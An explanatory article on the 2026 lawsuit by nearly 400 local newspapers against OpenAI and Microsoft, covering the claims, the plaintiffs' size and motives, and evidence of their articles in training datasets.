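# Why small local papers joined the 400-newspaper suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

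## The lawsuit of June 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

On 24 June 2026, 35 companies that publish nearly 400 local newspapers in 33 US states sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder and the maker of the Copilot assistant. They filed *Richner Communications, Inc. et al. v. Microsoft Corporation et al.*, No. 26-cv-5320 (the Richner suit), in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan. The publishers allege that the two companies copied hundreds of thousands of their articles, without permission or payment, to build AI products. One publisher has about 100 titles, and another has three employees. The plaintiffs include the publisher of the Valley News, which covers towns on both sides of the New Hampshire–Vermont border.

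The New York Times had sued the same two companies over the same practice in December 2023, and other publishers and authors had brought their own suits. A small paper could have stayed out and waited for the result. What the companies allegedly did with the articles, and which of those acts a given newspaper can legally sue over, help explain why these papers joined.

### Training and retrieval

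ChatGPT generates text with a large language model. To make one, developers gather an enormous amount of text, called training data, much of it copied from web pages. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then hides a token, usually the next one in the sentence, and the model guesses it. After "the school board voted to close the", a partly trained model might give a fair probability to "meeting" and almost none to "banana". The software compares the guess with what the reporter wrote and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its guesses. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write fluent text, and developers refine it further with selected material and human feedback.

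The finished model stores numbers, called parameters, rather than article files. But models can sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data when given the right prompt, which researchers call memorization. In Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), the 55-page document that opened the suit, the publishers treat memorization as evidence that the parameters contain retrievable copies of articles.

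Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a question. The system looks for relevant web pages, fetches their current text and passes it to the model, which writes an answer from it. Suppose a reader asks on Tuesday what the town council decided on Monday night. The decision can't be in the training data of a model trained months earlier, but the system can retrieve it as long as a reporter went to the meeting and the paper put the story online.

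A local paper has different complaints about training and retrieval. Training copies articles from its archive, and the copying is finished before any reader sees a result. Retrieval uses that morning's edition, so readers may not visit the paper's website, where it runs advertisements and offers subscriptions. Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs object to both practices.

### Copyright, fair use, registration and CMI

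Copyright gives the owner of a written work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. It begins as soon as the author writes the work down, and it protects the wording, not the facts. Anyone can repeat that the council raised the water rates, but copying the reporter's paragraphs about it may infringe the copyright.

The main defence in these cases is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. According to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers say that the companies made unlicensed copies to build competing products.

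Registration means recording a work with the US Copyright Office. An owner has the copyright without registering, but can't sue for infringement of a US work until it is registered. Many small papers have never registered their articles, and this requirement explains much of how the Richner suit is structured.

Copyright management information (CMI) is the identifying information that accompanies a work, such as its byline, title, copyright notice and terms of use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits knowingly removing CMI if the person also knows, or should know, that the removal will help or hide infringement. A DMCA claim does not require copyright registration.

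### Who brings which claim

The complaint has two copyright infringement counts and one DMCA count, and the publishers do not all bring the same counts. Press accounts of the claims differ. Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* reported three counts of copyright infringement, while MLex's *US local news owners sue Microsoft, OpenAI alleging infringement in AI training* (2026) mentioned direct and vicarious infringement.

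| Count | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Alleged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct copyright infringement | Five publishers with registered works: Arkansas Democrat-Gazette; Concord Publishing House; H.S. Gere & Sons; The New Mexican; Newspapers of New Hampshire | Microsoft and all ten OpenAI entities | Copying articles into training data, processing them on Microsoft's computers, and reproducing them in chatbot answers |
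| II. Vicarious copyright infringement | The same five | Microsoft and seven OpenAI entities | Profiting from infringement by others that they had the power to stop |
| III. Removal of CMI (DMCA) | All 35 publishers | The OpenAI entities only | Stripping bylines, titles, notices and terms of use from articles |

Thirty of the 35 publishers make no claim of copyright infringement in this suit and no claim against Microsoft. They claim only that OpenAI removed their bylines and notices. This matters for judging what a typical small paper can hope to win, and headlines about 400 papers suing two companies for mass infringement leave it out. The Valley News is in a stronger position than most because its publisher, Newspapers of New Hampshire, is one of the other five.

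The two groups could still change. Richner Communications and the others reserve the right to add registered works if discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, shows that the companies copied more of them. One publisher that could switch groups is Eagle Urban Media, which publishes the Brooklyn Daily Eagle. According to the complaint, it owns registered works, but it does not join the infringement counts.

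The publishers want a jury trial. They ask for statutory damages (sums that the law fixes within a range, with no need to prove actual loss), including the higher awards for willful infringement, or alternatively for compensation and the companies' profits. They also want their legal costs and a permanent order to stop the conduct. They name no total. Their most drastic request is an order that the companies remove every copy of the registered works from their training sets and from the models themselves. Removing an article from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file from a training set, since no identifiable group of parameters holds the article, and a strict order might mean retraining the model without it. This request covers only registered works, so the other 30 publishers seek only money and an order to stop.

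All of this is allegation so far; no court has ruled on the facts of the Richner suit.

### Why Microsoft is a defendant

OpenAI, not Microsoft, released ChatGPT, yet Microsoft heads the list of defendants. Part of the reason is money. According to Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion in all, and now holds roughly 27% of it. (Elsewhere in the complaint they give older terms, under which Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% of the company after that. OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025 replaced these.)

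The allegation about Microsoft's computers carries more weight than its investment in OpenAI, which alone would hardly make it an infringer. Microsoft built and operated a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, and the publishers say their articles were stored and processed on it during training. They claim that Microsoft took part in the copying or, failing that, is vicariously liable because it could have stopped the copying and made money by letting it continue. Microsoft also runs Copilot, which it launched as Bing Chat in February 2023 on top of OpenAI's model. When Copilot gives a user text from a local article, Microsoft itself distributes that text.

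The complaint is weakest on Microsoft's part in choosing the training data. The publishers plead this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims they suspect are true and hope to prove. News publishers in the older cases, who have already been through discovery, allege more specifically that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and ran a secret crawler for it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

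Two rulings by Sidney Stein, the judge in those older cases, affect how far such accusations can go. In August 2026 he refused to let the Times and a group of regional papers allege deeper involvement by Microsoft in training (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*). He ruled that they had not justified changing their theory so late, but he did not find that Microsoft was uninvolved. In April 2025 he dismissed the claims that Microsoft had removed CMI, according to the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (*Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims*, 2025). That dismissal is probably why the Richner publishers bring their DMCA count against OpenAI alone.

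### Not a class action

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the court certifies the class, the outcome generally binds every member who has not opted out, even those who never spoke to a lawyer. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over books on behalf of a class.

The 35 publishers are suing only for themselves. Each has to show that it owns the articles in question and that OpenAI and Microsoft wronged it in particular. Small publishers have a reason to join because those that don't will have no claim on any judgment or settlement the others obtain.

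The newspapers are represented by Platkin LLP, which Matthew Platkin founded in 2026 after four years as New Jersey's attorney general. Copyhype (2026), a copyright news site, described the case as the firm's first over the training of language models.

### The multidistrict litigation and the state of the case

When similar suits are pending in different federal districts, a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for the pretrial stage, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation, or MDL. This saves the parties from handing over the same documents and arguing the same motions in several courts, and prevents contradictory pretrial rulings. Each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and claims, and any suit that goes to trial normally returns to its original court.

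OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation to bring twelve suits in northern California and New York together in California. In April 2025 the panel's *Transfer Order* sent them to Judge Stein in Manhattan instead, as No. 25-md-03143.

Newer suits can also be transferred to Stein. On 2 October 2026, a group of publishers led by Emmerich Newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Mississippi, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World has since reported that one Mississippi newspaper suit, apparently this one, was conditionally transferred to Stein, while another, by Boone Newsmedia, remains in Mississippi. The Richner publishers filed in Manhattan, so their case needed no transfer from another district.

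Within days, however, on 29 June, a federal judge in New York asked the publishers why he should not stay their suit (put it on hold) until the summary judgment motions in the MDL were resolved, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, available when the facts that matter are not in real dispute.

The outcome of that request is unclear, but earlier latecomers all agreed to put their suits on hold. Stein's *Order* (2025) put the same question to the California Newspapers Partnership on 11 December 2025. Within about a week, that group and U.S. News & World Report had both agreed to a stay, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (2025). Encyclopaedia Britannica and the data company Gracenote accepted similar terms in April 2026, according to the blog's *Judge Stein grants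 stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026). The Richner suit was still pending two months after the judge's question. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) included it among 138 suits on 29 August, with no sign of a dismissal.

The older cases have proceeded without the June suit. Both sides filed for summary judgment on 4 September. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists the news plaintiffs in that round as the Times, the Daily News group, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. The Richner publishers are not among them. Hendrix reported that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. According to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), the written arguments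 on fair use were ending with filings of 23 November, which leaves the decision to Stein.

His ruling will not formally bind publishers who took no part in those motions. It will probably still decide many of the issues in their case, because they make nearly the same claims about the same models in the same court, and larger companies will have supplied the evidence and arguments.

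## What Valley News and other small-town papers have at stake

### The Valley News and its owner

Newspapers of New England, which owns the Valley News, was a plaintiff in the suit from the start. It is named on the first page of the complaint of 24 June 2026 and in Platkin LLP's press release of the same day, which ran as Insider NJ's *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026). Readers of the Valley News learned of the suit on 1 July from a story by David Brooks, a reporter at the Concord Monitor, which has the same owner. Brooks wrote that the company "has joined" the suit, which sounds as if it came in after the others.

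Newspapers of New England is suing with three subsidiaries. One of them, Newspapers of New Hampshire, publishes the Valley News, the Concord Monitor and the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript. The other two publish papers in western Massachusetts, including the Greenfield Recorder and the Daily Hampshire Gazette, which traces its history to 1786.

According to Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs, the New Hampshire subsidiary has about 120 employees and a paid circulation of about 16,000 across all its papers. The complaint gives no separate figures for the Valley News. The company's reporters cover the areas around Peterborough and Concord, the state capital, as well as 46 towns along the Connecticut River, which divides New Hampshire from Vermont. The Valley News covers the river towns. The 120 employees presumably include advertising and printing staff, so the number of reporters available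 for those towns must be much smaller.

The group's own coverage doesn't explain why it sued. The Valley News story quotes the complaint but nobody from the company, as does the nearly identical one Brooks wrote for the Concord Monitor. The Greenfield Recorder ran a separate story by Scott Merzbach, which also doesn't quote a publisher, editor or executive. The company may just be cautious, since companies in litigation usually leave public comment to their lawyers. Anyone who wants to know why the Valley News joined the suit therefore has to infer it from the complaint, how the paper makes money and what other owners have said.

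### What the papers live on

The publishers say in the complaint that they pay for their reporting with some mix of advertising, subscriptions and fees from other media companies, museums and libraries that license their articles. A small paper may have other income too. The Monadnock Ledger-Transcript's page for Brooks (2026), *Monitor joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft in AI training*, has an appeal for donations at the top and links for buying a subscription, advertising, placing a classified and submitting an obituary. The company's press is commercial, which normally means that it also prints for outside customers.

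Chatbots threaten subscriptions and web advertising much more than the rest of this income, because a reader who gets the substance of a Valley News story from a chatbot doesn't need to open it. The company's New Hampshire papers are small enough that losing 800 subscribers would cut their combined paid circulation by 5%. People will still want to announce a death in the local paper, and printing contracts don't depend on who reads the website.

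The publishers allege that Microsoft's products answer questions with their content "without necessarily directing the user to that site", which implies that some answers do include a link. A link might bring in a reader who had never heard of the paper. The complaint describes the damage in general terms: fewer subscribers, less advertising, licensing customers who see less reason to sign, and more trouble hiring and keeping journalists. It gives no count of lost visits or cancelled subscriptions for any of the 35 publishers. I therefore consider the loss of readers plausible but not yet demonstrated.

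Training affects a different asset, the archive. The Monadnock Ledger-Transcript traces its origins to 1849, and its subscription offer includes newly added archival stories. Newspapers of New Hampshire and the other four publishers with registered works have also put articles from old print editions on their websites. A twenty-year-old story about a zoning dispute attracts few readers and little advertising, but an AI developer who needs large amounts of edited text can still use it. When OpenAI trains a model on that story, the paper loses a fee it might have charged, rather than readers.

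### How small the plaintiffs are

The complaint gives staff numbers for every plaintiff except Newspapers of New England, whose employees are counted under its subsidiaries. Staffs range from three people to about 1,400.

| Publisher | What it publishes | Employees | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye Media Partners | The Rye Record, in the suburbs of New York City | 3 | 10,500 |
| Rust Publishing ID | Mountain Home News, Idaho | 6 | 1,170 |
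| D.A. Publishing | Standard Democrat, Missouri | 16 | 1,032 |
| AmNews | New York Amsterdam News | 18 full-time | 106,000 a month, print and digital |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | Valley News, Concord Monitor, Monadnock Ledger-Transcript | 120 | 16,000 paid |
| Richner Communications | Long Island Herald (24 editions), The Riverdale Press, The Jewish Star | 150 | Not given |
| CherryRoad Media | About 102 outlets in 19 states | 300 | 60,000 |
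| WEHCO Newspapers | Papers in Arkansas, Texarkana and Chattanooga | 602 | 67,609 paid subscribers |
| Ogden Newspapers | Papers in 17 states | 1,400 | 300,000 in print |

Circulation figures are a poor guide to size because the publishers count different things, so staff numbers are easier to compare. Some publishers report paid copies and others a total, and the Amsterdam News adds up a month of print and digital readers. Community Impact, a Texas publisher with about 165 employees, reports a circulation of 2 million, nearly seven times Ogden's.

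Of the 34 publishers with available staff figures, 16 have fewer than 50 employees and 13 have about 100 or more. The 16 smallest employ roughly 315 people in total, and Ogden employs more than four times as many. Ogden, WEHCO and CherryRoad together employ more than half of the plaintiffs' workers.

The 35 plaintiffs also represent fewer than 35 separate businesses. The complaint identifies two corporate families: Newspapers of New England with its three subsidiaries, and WEHCO with the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Names and addresses suggest three more. Three plaintiffs are called AIM Media, two Straus companies have headquarters in the same New York town, and five publishers, three of them named Rust, have headquarters in Cape Girardeau, Missouri. If those inferences are right, 16 of the 35 plaintiffs belong to five groups, and the plaintiffs have at most 24 independent owners.

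Some of the smallest papers belong to larger groups. The Mountain Home News has six employees in Idaho, but its publisher is based more than a thousand miles away in Missouri. The five Cape Girardeau companies employ about 147 people. The Rye Record, however, has no apparent affiliate among the plaintiffs. Its three employees put out a newspaper, two newsletters and a podcast, and they would have had great difficulty suing OpenAI by themselves.

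### Are they "mom-and-pop operations"?

*Local newspapers' AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (Dudley, 2026) quotes Matthew Platkin, the publishers' lawyer, calling them "largely mom-and-pop operations". Platkin told Brier Dudley, who edits the Seattle Times's Free Press Initiative, a project about the troubles of local newspapers, that most of the companies are family-owned and that they are not large hedge-fund operations. That description distinguishes them from the papers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital, which sued the same defendants in 2024.

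Platkin's phrase combines two separate claims, that the publishers are family-owned and that they are small. The complaint is worded more carefully, describing the publishers as "generally" independently owned and only "many" of them as family-owned small businesses. Its descriptions of the individual plaintiffs explicitly identify only Ogden, the largest, as family-owned. One family has owned Ogden since 1890, but few people would call a business with 1,400 employees in 17 states a mom-and-pop operation.

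"Mom-and-pop" looks less accurate when counting ownership groups rather than plaintiffs. Of the 24 apparent owners, nine have fewer than 50 employees and eleven have more than 100. The phrase fairly describes the Rye Record and perhaps the Patchogue Advance company on Long Island, which has 13 employees. It doesn't fit the Valley News's owner, which has about 175 employees in two states, although that is still a modest business.

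Platkin's description still has some merit if it refers to the papers rather than the companies that own them. CherryRoad has 300 employees and 102 outlets, or about three employees per outlet, the same number as at the Rye Record. Its average circulation per outlet is below 600. One of its papers may have a newsroom as small as any independent weekly's, however large its owner is.

A publisher's size matters for judging its motives for suing, though not for whether it owns a copyright or whether somebody removed its bylines. A three-person company needed a coalition to sue at all. Ogden might have managed alone, and it probably has more to claim, since its papers supply more than half of the plaintiffs' text in the larger of the two datasets that the complaint breaks down by publisher. Both companies are small beside OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

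### What the owners say

Zack Richner, whose family owns the first company listed among the plaintiffs, told Dudley that publishers don't oppose AI and that the tools may help journalists do their jobs. He objects that newspaper employees' work went into products worth enormous sums and the newspapers got none of the money. "We just want it to be shared fairly," he said.

Richner's argument doesn't quite address the question before the court, though many people who know nothing about copyright would find it persuasive. Copyright doesn't entitle everyone whose work contributed to a product to a share of the profits, and if a court finds that the training was fair use, the publishers can't demand a licence fee for it, however much OpenAI earns. Richner's own company is even less likely to get what he wants, because it is among the thirty publishers that sue only over the removal of CMI. The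 complaint seeks OpenAI's profits under that count, but the publishers would have to connect the profits to the missing bylines and notices, and it is hard to see how much of ChatGPT's revenue anyone could trace to those.

Richner's word "fairly" also leaves open how the 35 publishers would divide the money. If AI companies paid by the quantity of text, Ogden would get a large share and the Mountain Home News very little. A flat payment to each paper would favour CherryRoad, which has a hundred small titles. The publishers don't have to agree on a method until there is money to divide.

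Jeremy Gulban, who runs CherryRoad, gives a more strategic reason. He told Dudley that newspapers spent billions of dollars on websites meant to earn money from advertising and subscriptions, and now AI companies look set to make that money from articles they didn't write. Gulban was not in the business in the early 2000s, but he often hears from people who were that newspapers must not repeat the mistake they made online in those years, when "we gave away the content and hoped for the best".

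The comparison is a little unfair to earlier internet companies. Newspapers chose to publish free online, and search engines at least sent readers to their sites in return, whereas AI companies used the papers' articles as training data without asking. If anything, that difference strengthens Gulban's complaint. His practical point is also sound. Once a product built on free articles has hundreds of millions of users, publishers will find it much harder to start charging for those articles. An owner who believes this has a reason to sue now, even if the damages turn out to be small, because the suit puts AI companies on notice that they may have to pay for future articles.

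Gulban's position is more awkward for past articles. He began buying newspapers in 2020, but the larger dataset in the complaint comes from a 2019 copy of the web, so the CherryRoad articles in it predate his ownership. CherryRoad may well have bought the rights along with the newspapers, but it will have to show that it did, and perhaps also that it acquired the right to sue over copying under earlier owners. The publishers also allege later copying, which would not raise the same difficulty.

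Neither Richner nor Gulban told Dudley that his company had already lost readers or revenue to a chatbot. Richner spoke about a share of the gains, and Gulban about who will earn money from news in the future. Dudley, who supports the suit, would have had good reason to print a figure for losses. The two men seem more likely to want payment and a say in the rules than to be trying to recover a known loss.

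On 16 September 2026, Platkin LLP filed a second complaint in the same court for 26 more local, regional and specialty publishers. Jason Pramas, executive director of the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, reported the filing to its readers in *Editor's Note* (Pramas, 2026). He calls the case a class action and counts 34 publishers in the June group, but the June complaint has 35 plaintiffs and is not a class action.

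Pramas's organisation has a different business from Ogden's or CherryRoad's. It asks readers for tax-deductible donations and lets other community news outlets in Massachusetts use its stories for free, so it can hardly object to free copying in itself. Pramas objects that OpenAI and Microsoft took the articles for a commercial product without asking or paying. He expects a long wait before any money arrives, if it ever does.

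## The evidence that local articles were in the training data

An editor at the Valley News can't check whether OpenAI copied a particular story about the school budget, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and nobody can search a model's parameters for an article. Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence. Their lawyers hired a technical consultant, who looked for the papers' websites in two public datasets that resemble the ones OpenAI used.

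### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), names five training datasets and gives the size of each. The two that matter to newspapers are Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, and WebText2, which consists of pages that people had linked to online. OpenAI didn't list the websites in either, so a publisher could learn what kind of source OpenAI used but not whether its own pages were included. The publishers allege that OpenAI stopped disclosing meaningful information about its training data when it released GPT-3 in May 2020. That is a little unfair given what the paper disclosed, and their own argument depends on those disclosures. OpenAI later disclosed less, and in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it explicitly withheld how it had built the dataset.

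Other developers publish much more about their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the open model of that name, gives the range of 104 Common Crawl snapshots its developers started from and describes how they filtered the data. A publisher with some technical help could download the same snapshots and work out which of its pages probably got through the filters.

OpenAI may also be able to check directly whether local articles were in its training data. In July 2026 the New York Times and other news organisations accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search that data for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the accusation is right, OpenAI could easily search for the Valley News's articles, but the paper can demand a search only in discovery.

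The older cases show that discovery can produce an estimate of how many articles were used in training. The news publishers in those cases are suing over 10.8 million articles. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of them, or 58%, were used in training, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The local papers' share could be quite different, since some of the Times's articles date from 1928. Still, a newspaper can't assume that OpenAI used everything it ever put online.

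### The OpenWebText count

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI included only links with at least three "karma", a measure of other users' approval. OpenAI did not release WebText, but in 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a public imitation called OpenWebText. The consultant found about 3.4 million tokens in OpenWebText from the websites of 21 of the 35 publishers.

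*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) equates 50 tokens with roughly 37 words, so a 500-word story is about 675 tokens long. At that length, OpenWebText contains the equivalent of about 5,000 articles from all the publishers combined. Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the Valley News, accounts for 142,467 tokens, or about 210 articles.

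OpenWebText follows the same selection rule as OpenAI's own dataset, WebText, although the two won't match page for page. An article in OpenWebText therefore had a good chance of being in WebText, and also in WebText2, the expanded version that OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI relied heavily on WebText2. In training GPT-3, it used that text an average of 2.9 times but used less than half of the Common Crawl data it had.

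The selection rule also explains why the numbers are small. A story about a planning board is included only if someone posts it on Reddit and other people upvote it, which rarely happens. The consultant found no text from 14 publishers, including Richner Communications and Ogden, the largest plaintiff.

### The C4 count

The second dataset, C4, is a filtered English-language version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google made it for their own model and published the method in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). OpenAI had no part in making C4, but it also started from Common Crawl, using 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019 for GPT-3. The April 2019 snapshot may well be one of them.

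The table gives the consultant's counts for ten of the publishers, with the C4 figures converted at 675 tokens per article.

| Publisher | C4 tokens | Rough number of articles in C4 | OpenWebText tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogden Newspapers | 71,039,148 | 105,000 | None listed |
| CherryRoad Media | 15,854,582 | 23,500 | 550,205 |
| Richner Communications | 2,963,190 | 4,400 | None listed |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | 2,346,200 | 3,500 | 142,467 |
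| Rye Media Partners | 118,855 | 180 | None listed |
| Rust Publishing ID | 75,875 | 110 | None listed |
| Wick Communications | 389,483 | 580 | 980 |
| White Mountain Publishing | 2,827 | 4 | 96,772 |
| AIM Media Indiana | 1,487 | 2 | 891,256 |
| The New Mexican | 334 | Less than 1 | 14,848 |

The estimate of 3,500 for the Valley News's publisher depends on the assumed story length. If its stories average 800 words, the number falls to about 2,200. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 holds 156 billion tokens from 365 million pages, an average of 427 tokens per page. At that length, the same text would fill about 5,500 pages. All three estimates cover the company's three newspapers together. The publishers attached a breakdown by web domain as Exhibit F, which should separate the Valley News from the other two.

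The consultant counted text on the publishers' websites, which isn't quite the same as articles they own. Local news sites carry event listings, and many run Associated Press stories, which a paper can't sue over merely because it printed them.

The C4 table adds up to about 129 million tokens, although the publishers describe the total as "more than 115 million". Ogden accounts for 55% of the tokens in the table. The total is equivalent to about 191,000 articles of 500 words each, or about 302,000 pages of C4's average length. The publishers' claim that OpenAI copied "hundreds of thousands" of articles is therefore about right, if most of this text also reached OpenAI.

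The 35 publishers supplied about 0.08% of C4, or one token in 1,200, assuming that the consultant counted tokens in roughly the same way as Dodge and colleagues. The New Hampshire company supplied one in 66,000. The copying is no less real for a paper with a small share, but the figures suggest that OpenAI could have done without any one of these publishers.

It is harder to estimate how many of the articles in C4 were also in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI cut its Common Crawl download from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping the pages that most resembled text it considered high-quality and removing near-duplicates. That left 410 billion tokens from 41 snapshots, or about 10 billion per snapshot. Raffel and colleagues kept 156 billion from one snapshot. By that crude measure, roughly one C4 page in sixteen would have passed OpenAI's filter. About 12,000 of the local publishers' articles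 would remain from that snapshot, including perhaps 220 from New Hampshire.

This estimate is probably too low. Part of the difference between the two datasets comes from OpenAI's removal of pages that appeared in several snapshots, and a filter that favoured good prose should have kept edited news stories at a higher rate than average. The other 40 snapshots would add more articles. But GPT-3 trained on only about 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text, so some articles that OpenAI copied into the dataset never influenced the model. Those articles are still relevant to the suit because the publishers object to the copying as well as the training.

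It would be very surprising if OpenAI had copied nothing from the Valley News and its sister papers, but the publishers can't yet name the articles. Their evidence is also much better for GPT-2 and GPT-3 than for later models, because a snapshot from 2019 doesn't include stories written since. For those, they can only allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI continued to use the same kinds of sources.

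### Why some counts are so low

The Santa Fe New Mexican employs 150 people, but its publisher has only 334 tokens in C4, less than one average page. The cleaning rules that Raffel and colleagues used could explain this. They discarded any page with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code, so one bracket in a website's template could eliminate every story on the site. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, which might remove stories where a paywall shows only the opening lines. The New Mexican may also have blocked Common Crawl's software or used a different web address at the time. The publishers don't offer an explanation.

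AIM Media Indiana has only 1,487 tokens in C4 but 891,256 in OpenWebText, more than any other plaintiff. Its articles were evidently online and readable by software, so its low count in C4 must result from how C4 was crawled or cleaned. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl differently, so a publisher that barely appears in C4 could be well represented in GPT-3's training data, or the reverse.

The New Mexican's low count is a bigger problem than AIM's because The New Mexican is one of the five publishers suing for copyright infringement. Even with OpenWebText included, the consultant found the equivalent of about 22 of its articles. The five together have 7.6 million tokens in C4, only 6% of the plaintiffs' total, and the Valley News's publisher has the most. The complaint lists registered works in its exhibits, but its main text never matches a registered article with a copy in either dataset. The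 five will need to make that match, and The New Mexican will probably need OpenAI's own files to do it.

### How bylines and notices disappear

A story on a newspaper's website is surrounded by material such as a menu, a headline, a byline, advertisements and a footer with the copyright notice and a link to the terms of use. A developer training a language model mostly wants the text of the story. OpenAI said in its GPT-2 paper that it extracted this text with two free tools, Dragnet and Newspaper.

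Dragnet separates a page's main content from everything around it. Its creators described its purpose as removing "navigation chrome, advertising blocks, copyright notices and the like". It probably also removes bylines that sit outside the main text. Newspaper also extracts the body of an article, but it can return the title and author separately on request. The publishers believe that OpenAI didn't request them. They reason that Dragnet generally doesn't return titles and authors, and that OpenAI presumably wanted consistent data.

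They also argue that OpenAI removed the information deliberately. They say that anyone who read the public descriptions of these tools would have known what the tools left out, and that OpenAI stood to benefit, because a chatbot that had learned to attach copyright notices to its answers might worry its users and alert the publishers.

The publishers' claim about knowledge is strong, since OpenAI's engineers almost certainly knew that a tool for isolating article text discards the rest of the page. Their claim about motive is much more speculative. A developer with no interest in hiding anything would still remove footers, because repeated copyright notices teach a model very little. Dragnet's creators grouped copyright notices with menus and advertisements for the same reason. The distinction matters because the DMCA requires a link between removing the CMI and helping or hiding infringement.

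OpenAI may not have used Dragnet and Newspaper on Common Crawl at all, though the publishers suspect it did because it never announced a change. *The Pile* (2021), a paper about another public training dataset, reports that earlier projects, including GPT-3, mainly used text that Common Crawl had already extracted from web pages, which often still contains menus and page footers. The paper also describes the cleaning for GPT-3 as working on whole documents, which would keep or reject a page without removing its notices. If that is right, many of the local papers' copyright notices may have gone into GPT-3's training data along with the articles.

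The publishers answer with Exhibit G, which, according to the complaint, shows stories from the Long Island Herald and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that appear in C4 without titles, bylines, dates or notices. They conclude that OpenAI removed these details. The examples don't support that conclusion, because Raffel and colleagues at Google filtered the articles for C4 without OpenAI's involvement. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which headlines and bylines rarely do. Their filter would remove "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons", a Herald headline that the publishers reproduce.

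WebText is better evidence because OpenAI has acknowledged using the tools on it. The publishers say that other plaintiffs' articles appear in WebText in full but without CMI, and they expect that theirs do too. The New Hampshire company can reasonably argue this because about 210 of its articles are in OpenWebText. Richner Communications is in a weaker position. Removal of CMI is its only claim, and the consultant found none of its text in OpenWebText, which imitates the only dataset where OpenAI is known to have used the tools.

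### Whether ChatGPT repeats local articles

The main text of the complaint contains no ChatGPT or Copilot answer copied from any of the 35 publishers. If ChatGPT had reproduced a long passage from the Valley News, for example, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had trained a model on it. The publishers rely instead on tests by the Times, the Daily News and others, which in some instances drew hundreds of words of a single article from OpenAI's models. They say that OpenAI has since withdrawn those versions of ChatGPT, and that the old versions would have reproduced local stories "if prompted to do so".

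Research on Times articles makes that prediction doubtful. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) tried to make GPT-4 recite 99 articles from the Times's lawsuit, 100 arbitrary older Times articles, and 90 published too late to be in its training data. With the method closest to the Times's own, the longest exact match averaged about 70 characters for the lawsuit articles and 31 for the arbitrary ones, barely more than the 27 for the articles published too late. The true gap between the lawsuit articles and the rest is probably wider, because these averages exclude the 69% of attempts on the lawsuit articles that refusals and OpenAI's filter blocked.

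The main reason seems to be repetition. Freeman and colleagues found that models were much more likely to memorize articles that many websites had republished. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) reports a similar but moderate pattern in a news recommendation system, with a correlation of about 0.3 between how often a headline appeared in the training data and how likely the system was to reproduce it word for word. A famous Times investigation may appear on hundreds of sites, while a story about a road closure in Lebanon, New Hampshire, probably appears on one. Models are therefore unlikely to memorize local papers' articles, except perhaps the occasional story that spreads nationally.

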